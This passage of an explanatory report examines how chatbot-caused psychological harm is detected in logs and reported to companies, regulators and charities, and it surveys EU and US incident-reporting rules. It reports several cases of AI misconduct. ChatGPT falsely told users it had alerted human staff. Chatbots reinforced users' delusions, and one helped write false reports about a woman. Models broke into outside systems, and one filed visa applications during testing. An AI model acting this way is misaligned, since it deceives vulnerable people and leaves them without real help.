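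ChatGPT had made this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't send a conversation for human review and can't see whether an automatic system has flagged it. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, and the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

The log makes Brooks's story much easier to believe because it shows that ChatGPT told him it had alerted OpenAI on his behalf. Without the log, someone who heard this from a recently deluded man might reasonably take it for another delusion. But the log couldn't show whether ChatGPT had sent an alert, so Adler had to ask OpenAI.

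According to Adler, OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This suggests that OpenAI could have detected at least some of what went wrong. It does not show whether the tools were checking his conversations at the time, whether anyone saw a warning, or how often the same tools would flag harmless chats.

### Who should be able to read them?

Clio's privacy steps would hide Martin from analysts, so Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check when it uses Clio for safety investigations. In these investigations, a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues say designated staff may then read conversations flagged for breaking the rules.

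These arrangements suit cases where people misuse Claude, and Anthropic removed accounts in all three cases of abuse in the paper. Martin has broken no rules, and losing his account would not repair his relationship with his sister. It is much less clear what a company should do after finding someone like him. A message saying that staff had read his chats might alarm a man who already thinks people are conspiring against him.

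The ordinary version of Clio carries some risk too. Tamkin and colleagues explain that they can't mathematically guarantee privacy because Clio produces free text, so they rely on several layers of protection and on testing. Their audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final summaries. But if each group contained at least 50 conversations, there were at most 100 summaries to check. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 100 summaries would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent.

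Developers have good reasons not to publish their logs, but without them outsiders cannot repeat a calculation like OpenAI's. Moore, Anthis and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers, including uncertain cases that might reveal early warning signs. They also recommend caution about any percentage based on a model's labels, including their own, since models confuse role-play with sincere statements. If a developer ran the group's public labelling tool on its own logs and published the totals, outsiders would still have to trust it to choose a fair sample. An independent auditor working inside the company could choose the sample and check some of the labels by hand, without any conversations leaving the company.

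Consent is simplest when people donate their logs to a particular study, as the participants did here. Even then, donors can consent only for themselves. Martin's chats are full of details about his sister and his colleagues, none of whom would know that researchers were reading about them.

People who use an app have agreed to its terms, but the terms may not tell them who will hold their conversations in a few years. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, a statement from Oregon's justice department, the company's assets included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts. Over 2.1 million of those accounts were registered to minors, some of whom had talked about suicide in their chats.

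CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*, citing court documents, reports that the winning bidder was Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by a venture fund. Character.AI confirmed in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that adults' chat histories would go to the buyer with the platform. The company said this was not a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner would keep the service running and users would keep their accounts. The deal excluded the accounts and data of users under 18. As of 2 December, the sale still needed a judge's approval, with hearings scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

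IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* notes that Character.AI's privacy policy had stated that it did not sell personal information for money. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the buyer's opening bid depended on a court order letting the chats be transferred without asking users for consent again. A coalition of states objected that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data. At the states' urging, the court appointed an independent ombudsman to review the sale and recommend safeguards, according to Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*.

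The states also said that the planned sale included risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged, IBTimes UK reports. Any company that searches its logs for people in danger will create such records, and they may be more sensitive than the chats. The company could protect users by deleting both the chats and the records after a few weeks, but then nobody could use the logs to study a harm that takes three months to develop.

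## Where can a user report harm from an AI system, and what happens to the report?

Suppose Martin's sister decides in the fourth month to tell someone what has happened to him. She can write to the company, complain to a consumer regulator, or contact a charity or research project. Someone will probably read her account, but nobody is obliged to investigate it or tell her what they find. Several new laws require AI companies to report serious incidents to a government, but the company usually decides whether an incident qualifies.

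### Telling the company

The easiest channel is the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's reply. Only Martin could use it. His sister can't open his account, so she would have to look for a form or an address. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* examined the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that six explicitly mention a channel for reporting problems. Anthropic, for example, has an email address for user safety. The other five may have channels that their frameworks don't mention, and a worried relative is unlikely to read a safety framework. Eight of the 11 offer bug bounties, which pay people for finding faults, mostly in security.

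In March 2025, a mother in Utah complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, because she couldn't find a phone number for OpenAI. Her son was having delusions, and she said that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* published her complaint along with several others.

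Another of these complaints came from a ChatGPT subscriber in Pennsylvania with dangerously high blood pressure, who had asked the chatbot to save some writing. It said several times that it had alerted human support staff, that it was contacting them every hour, and that the subscriber could rest because help was coming. None of this was true, and ChatGPT's promises to Allan Brooks were also false. A false promise like this can be worse than having no reporting channel, because the person stops looking for a real one.

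Even when a report reaches the company's staff, the sender may not see any result. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* describes a lawsuit by a Californian woman who alleges that her former boyfriend became delusional after months of using GPT-4o. She also alleges that it helped him write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. In November 2025 she filed an abuse report with OpenAI. The company replied that the report was serious and that it would investigate carefully, but she says she heard nothing more. Police arrested the man in January on charges that included bomb threats.

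These are one side's allegations. OpenAI may have acted on her report without telling her, since it has a duty to protect its users' privacy. But she was complaining about someone else's conversations, so she could not have used a feedback button or sent the company the chats.

Companies seldom publish anything about individual reports. OpenAI and Anthropic explained the faults in GPT-4o and Claude only after many people had complained about the same thing.

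### Telling a regulator

Complaints to the FTC go into Consumer Sentinel, a database it shares with other law enforcement agencies. An FTC spokesperson told FedScoop (*Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*) that the agency does not respond to each complaint but uses complaints to decide what to investigate. Some complaints became public because journalists filed freedom of information requests.

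Gizmodo asked in 2025 for the past year's complaints about ChatGPT and received 93. Some were about subscriptions that were hard to cancel, and one person blamed ChatGPT's feeding advice for making a puppy ill. Gizmodo printed eight of the complaints, all made between February and July 2025, in an article on mental health. Seven describe delusions, fear or serious distress in the writer or a relative. In the eighth, a self-described independent researcher mentioned no harm to any particular person but said that ChatGPT had admitted to being dangerous.

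Gizmodo chose which complaints to print, so there may have been more than seven of this kind among the 93. It could not check the stories because the FTC had removed personal details. Seven complaints are also almost no evidence of how common such harm was among ChatGPT's users, then about 700 million a week, because few people who had come to harm would have thought of writing to the FTC.

Two of the complaints give exact dates, 3 to 5 April and 11 April 2025. OpenAI did not release its flattering update to GPT-4o until 24 April, so that update can't have caused whatever happened in those conversations.

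Complaints like these can be hard to interpret. One from Washington state concerns 71 exchanges in 57 minutes, in which ChatGPT kept assuring a user that they were not hallucinating and then took it back. The complaint is presented as "testimony from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT helped to write it. In another, a subscriber from North Carolina accuses OpenAI of stealing their "soulprint" to update its model, and ends by asking for help and saying that they feel very alone. If chatbots can encourage delusions, some of the people they harm will write complaints like this one, which an official might dismiss as delusional.

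FedScoop obtained about 200 complaints against several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It could not verify them, and some people had confused xAI with cryptocurrency services. One person reported uncontrollable shaking and being unable to eat after OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model that several researchers had found to encourage delusions. Anyone counting complaints about psychological harm would have to decide whether to count this complaint together with those about harm from using GPT-4o.

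Organisations can complain too. In June 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP, 2025) and consumer, privacy and labour groups asked the FTC to investigate Character.AI and Meta for offering chatbots that pose as licensed therapists. A complaint from a group like this can include examples from many users and an argument about which law the company broke, neither of which Martin's sister could supply.

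The FTC has since investigated chatbots, though it is hard to tell how much the complaints influenced this. In September 2025 it voted 3–0 to order seven companies to explain, among other things, how they limit harm to children. In October 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The subpoenas followed several incidents in which the companies' models got into other organisations' computers, so gradual harm to users may not have been the main concern.

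State officials can also sue. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that eight states did so in October, alleging that ChatGPT reinforces delusions and that OpenAI misled people about its safety. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. If the states win, a judge could order OpenAI to change ChatGPT, which no charity or researcher can do.

### Telling a charity or the public

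A support group such as the Human Line Project can let Martin's sister talk with people who have been through the same thing, which a regulator's database can't do. It can also pass her account to researchers, but readers of their work would see it only as part of a percentage.

If she posted on Reddit instead, her story might reach an official record without her knowing. The OECD's *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (2025), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes users who believed that ChatGPT was divine or had awakened them as prophets. It draws on several Reddit posts and a feature in *Rolling Stone*. An AI system wrote the summary, which treats the harm to these users as real and directly influenced by ChatGPT's replies. The laws that require companies to report incidents are much narrower.

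### What companies must tell governments

In June 2024, *Safe beyond sale*, a blog post for the Ada Lovelace Institute, described all reporting of AI incidents as voluntary (Stein and Dunlop, 2024). The European Union had adopted its AI Act two weeks earlier, but the Act's reporting duties did not apply yet. California and New York have since passed laws that also require some reporting.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What they must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
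|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Most duties for high-risk systems postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents and possible remedies | Without undue delay | Applies |
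| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force |
| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots, to the Office of Suicide Prevention | Number of referrals to crisis services, and safety procedures | Yearly | In force, with the first reports due in July 2027 |
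| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to the state | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act counts an incident as serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment. Under Article 73, a provider has two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious incidents.

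Martin's case would probably not qualify under Article 73. The article covers only high-risk systems, such as ones employers use to choose staff or banks use to assess borrowers, and a general chatbot usually isn't one. A false belief about colleagues and a break with his sister may also not count as serious harm to his health, although a stay in a psychiatric hospital might. The provider also has to report only once it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm.

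The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. But the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, moved the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it is unlikely to produce many reports before those duties take effect.

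The models behind popular chatbots are more likely to fall under Article 55, which applies to the most powerful general-purpose models. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover these models. They have their own reporting template, published in November 2025, which follows the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The code helps companies show they are obeying the law.

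Of these rules, the code comes closest to covering Martin's case. It explicitly includes serious harm to mental health, which companies that have signed it must report within 15 days. They also agree to look for incidents in outside sources, such as news articles and social media, and to tell users about any channel for reporting incidents directly. But a company would still have to accept that Martin's harm was serious and that its model had contributed to it.

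California's SB 53 is aimed at disasters. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" includes death or injury caused by someone stealing a model or by its developer losing control of it. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls also counts if this makes a catastrophe much more likely. A chatbot misleading Martin for three months would not meet the definition. Even a user's suicide would probably not count unless it also involved a stolen or uncontrolled model.

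SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for both developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. But the person reporting must explain why the event is a critical safety incident, and Martin's sister couldn't honestly do that. The law also exempts the reports from public records requests, but from 2027 the office must publish an annual summary that doesn't identify anyone.

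New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition. An earlier version of the act tied safety incidents to "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Martin's case falls well outside both definitions.

California's SB 243 is the only one of these laws written for companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. The yearly report gives the number of these referrals. That number could rise because more users were in danger or because the chatbot had become better at noticing them. Martin would not be counted, because he has never mentioned suicide. The law also lets people sue an operator if they were injured by its violation of the rules, which may help some families more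 than the reports do.

In October 2026 the White House demanded that AI companies disclose and fix security incidents involving their models, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The demand came after one of Anthropic's models, during testing, submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. The White House's statement named no penalties, and the demand doesn't concern psychological harm.

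Under all these rules except SB 243, the duty to report depends on what the company concludes about an event. A user's complaint may alert the company to a problem, but the company does not have to pass the complaint on. Drug companies in the United States have less discretion. They must report a serious and unexpected reaction in a patient who took their drug within 15 days of learning about it, whether or not they think the drug caused it. If chatbot companies had a similar duty, a letter from Martin's sister saying he had been hospitalized might be enough to require a report.

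### Fitting a slow harm into a form

Even if a company wanted to report Martin's case, the forms would not fit it well. The Commission's template for high-risk systems has fields for the dates when the incident started, ended and was detected. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that the template doesn't define these dates. The end could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. For Martin, the harm might have started in the third week, when he first mentioned his colleagues, or in the tenth, when he turned against his sister. The harm has not ended, although he may have stopped using the chatbot.

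The paper also discusses how to count harm that one model spreads across many people. If a chatbot slightly distorts the beliefs of 10,000 users, a company could call this 10,000 minor incidents, none of which it has to report, or one serious incident, which it must report. The laws don't clearly settle which count applies.

The forms also differ in whose harm they record. The Commission's form focuses on users, while the OECD's framework for incident reports also covers harm to other groups, such as children or businesses. Martin's sister and the woman in California both blame chatbots that they were not using themselves. The sister has lost contact with her brother, and the woman says that a chatbot helped a man to ruin her reputation.

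The paper proposes an initial report that asks only for what people can reasonably know, such as the system, how someone was using it, the kind of harm and a suspected cause. Each answer would be marked as known, estimated or unknown, and more detail could follow. This would suit Martin's sister, who knows roughly when he changed but not which model he was using. The paper also notes that researchers have done little work on how to help the public report incidents.

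### Reporting a flaw instead of an injury

Another approach is to report what the system does without having to show that it hurt anyone. Longpre and colleagues (2025) propose this in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, modeled on how researchers disclose security holes in software. A person who finds a flaw would describe it in a standard report, with enough detail for others to reproduce it. Developers would accept reports about any kind of flaw, not just security flaws, and promise not to take legal action against people who investigate in good faith. A coordinating body would pass each report to every company it might affect, since different models often share weaknesses.

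This would avoid the argument over whether the chatbot caused Martin's beliefs. If he shared his conversations, a researcher could look for a pattern in them and test whether it recurs in a fresh copy of the model. The researcher might then report that in 40 per cent of attempts, the model agrees there is a plot after 100 messages about hostile colleagues. An engineer could check that claim and try to fix the problem without meeting Martin.

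But Martin's sister has no logs and couldn't run the test, so the proposal would mostly help researchers. It also relies on someone reproducing the flaw, which may be hard if the flaw depends on memories stored in Martin's account. Flaw reports would therefore work best alongside a channel where people can just describe what happened to them.

### The case against wider duties

Critics of wider reporting duties can reasonably point to the cost. OpenAI's estimates imply that about 560,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose that OpenAI had to review and report each of them, and that each took ten minutes. It would need

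560,000 × 10 / 60 ≈ 93,000 hours a week,

or more than 2,300 people working full time. The authorities would then need staff to read the reports, most of which would describe people whom ChatGPT had not harmed.

But nobody needs to review every case. A company could report totals and have people examine a random sample of 1,000 conversations, which would take about 170 hours at ten minutes each. It could investigate individual complaints only when they described a death, a hospital admission or something similarly serious. An organisation could also combine users' reports and look for patterns, as Dai and colleagues propose. Many weak reports would then be less of a problem than if someone had to judge each one.

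A narrower duty also has a drawback, because companies' automatic systems miss some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Those incidents were service failures, which software should detect more easily than a user's growing suspicion of his colleagues.

Privacy is a more difficult objection. A company that must report psychological harm has a reason to search everyone's conversations for it, and a government that receives the results learns who confides in a chatbot. Stein and Dunlop favour much more monitoring of AI after release but warn that governments scanning people's chats would limit political freedom. They suggest less monitoring for consumer products than for industrial ones.

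Totals and samples would reduce this risk, although people can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed. Stein and Dunlop give the example of Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives anonymised payment data from credit card companies. Reports that users choose to send are less intrusive than searches, but Martin wouldn't send one because he doesn't think he has been harmed.

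Reporting duties may also discourage companies from looking for harm. A company that studies whether its chatbot makes people delusional creates documents that could be used against it in court, and OpenAI already faces dozens of private lawsuits. In January 2026, the law firm that had represented Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide, asked the FTC for its internal assessments of harm to children and its communications with AI companies. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*, which describes the request, suggests that such records could help future plaintiffs argue that companies had known about the danger.

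According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure companies a little, but it doesn't stop a plaintiff from using the facts in a report. A law could keep the reports out of court. Companies would then have less to fear from looking for harm, but families like Garcia's could lose some of their best evidence.

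Governments could instead require every large developer to check a random sample of conversations for harm and let an outside auditor see the results. A company could then no longer protect itself by not looking, and the sample would include people who had never complained. Martin's sister would still need somewhere to report harm, because the auditor would see only what Martin had typed.
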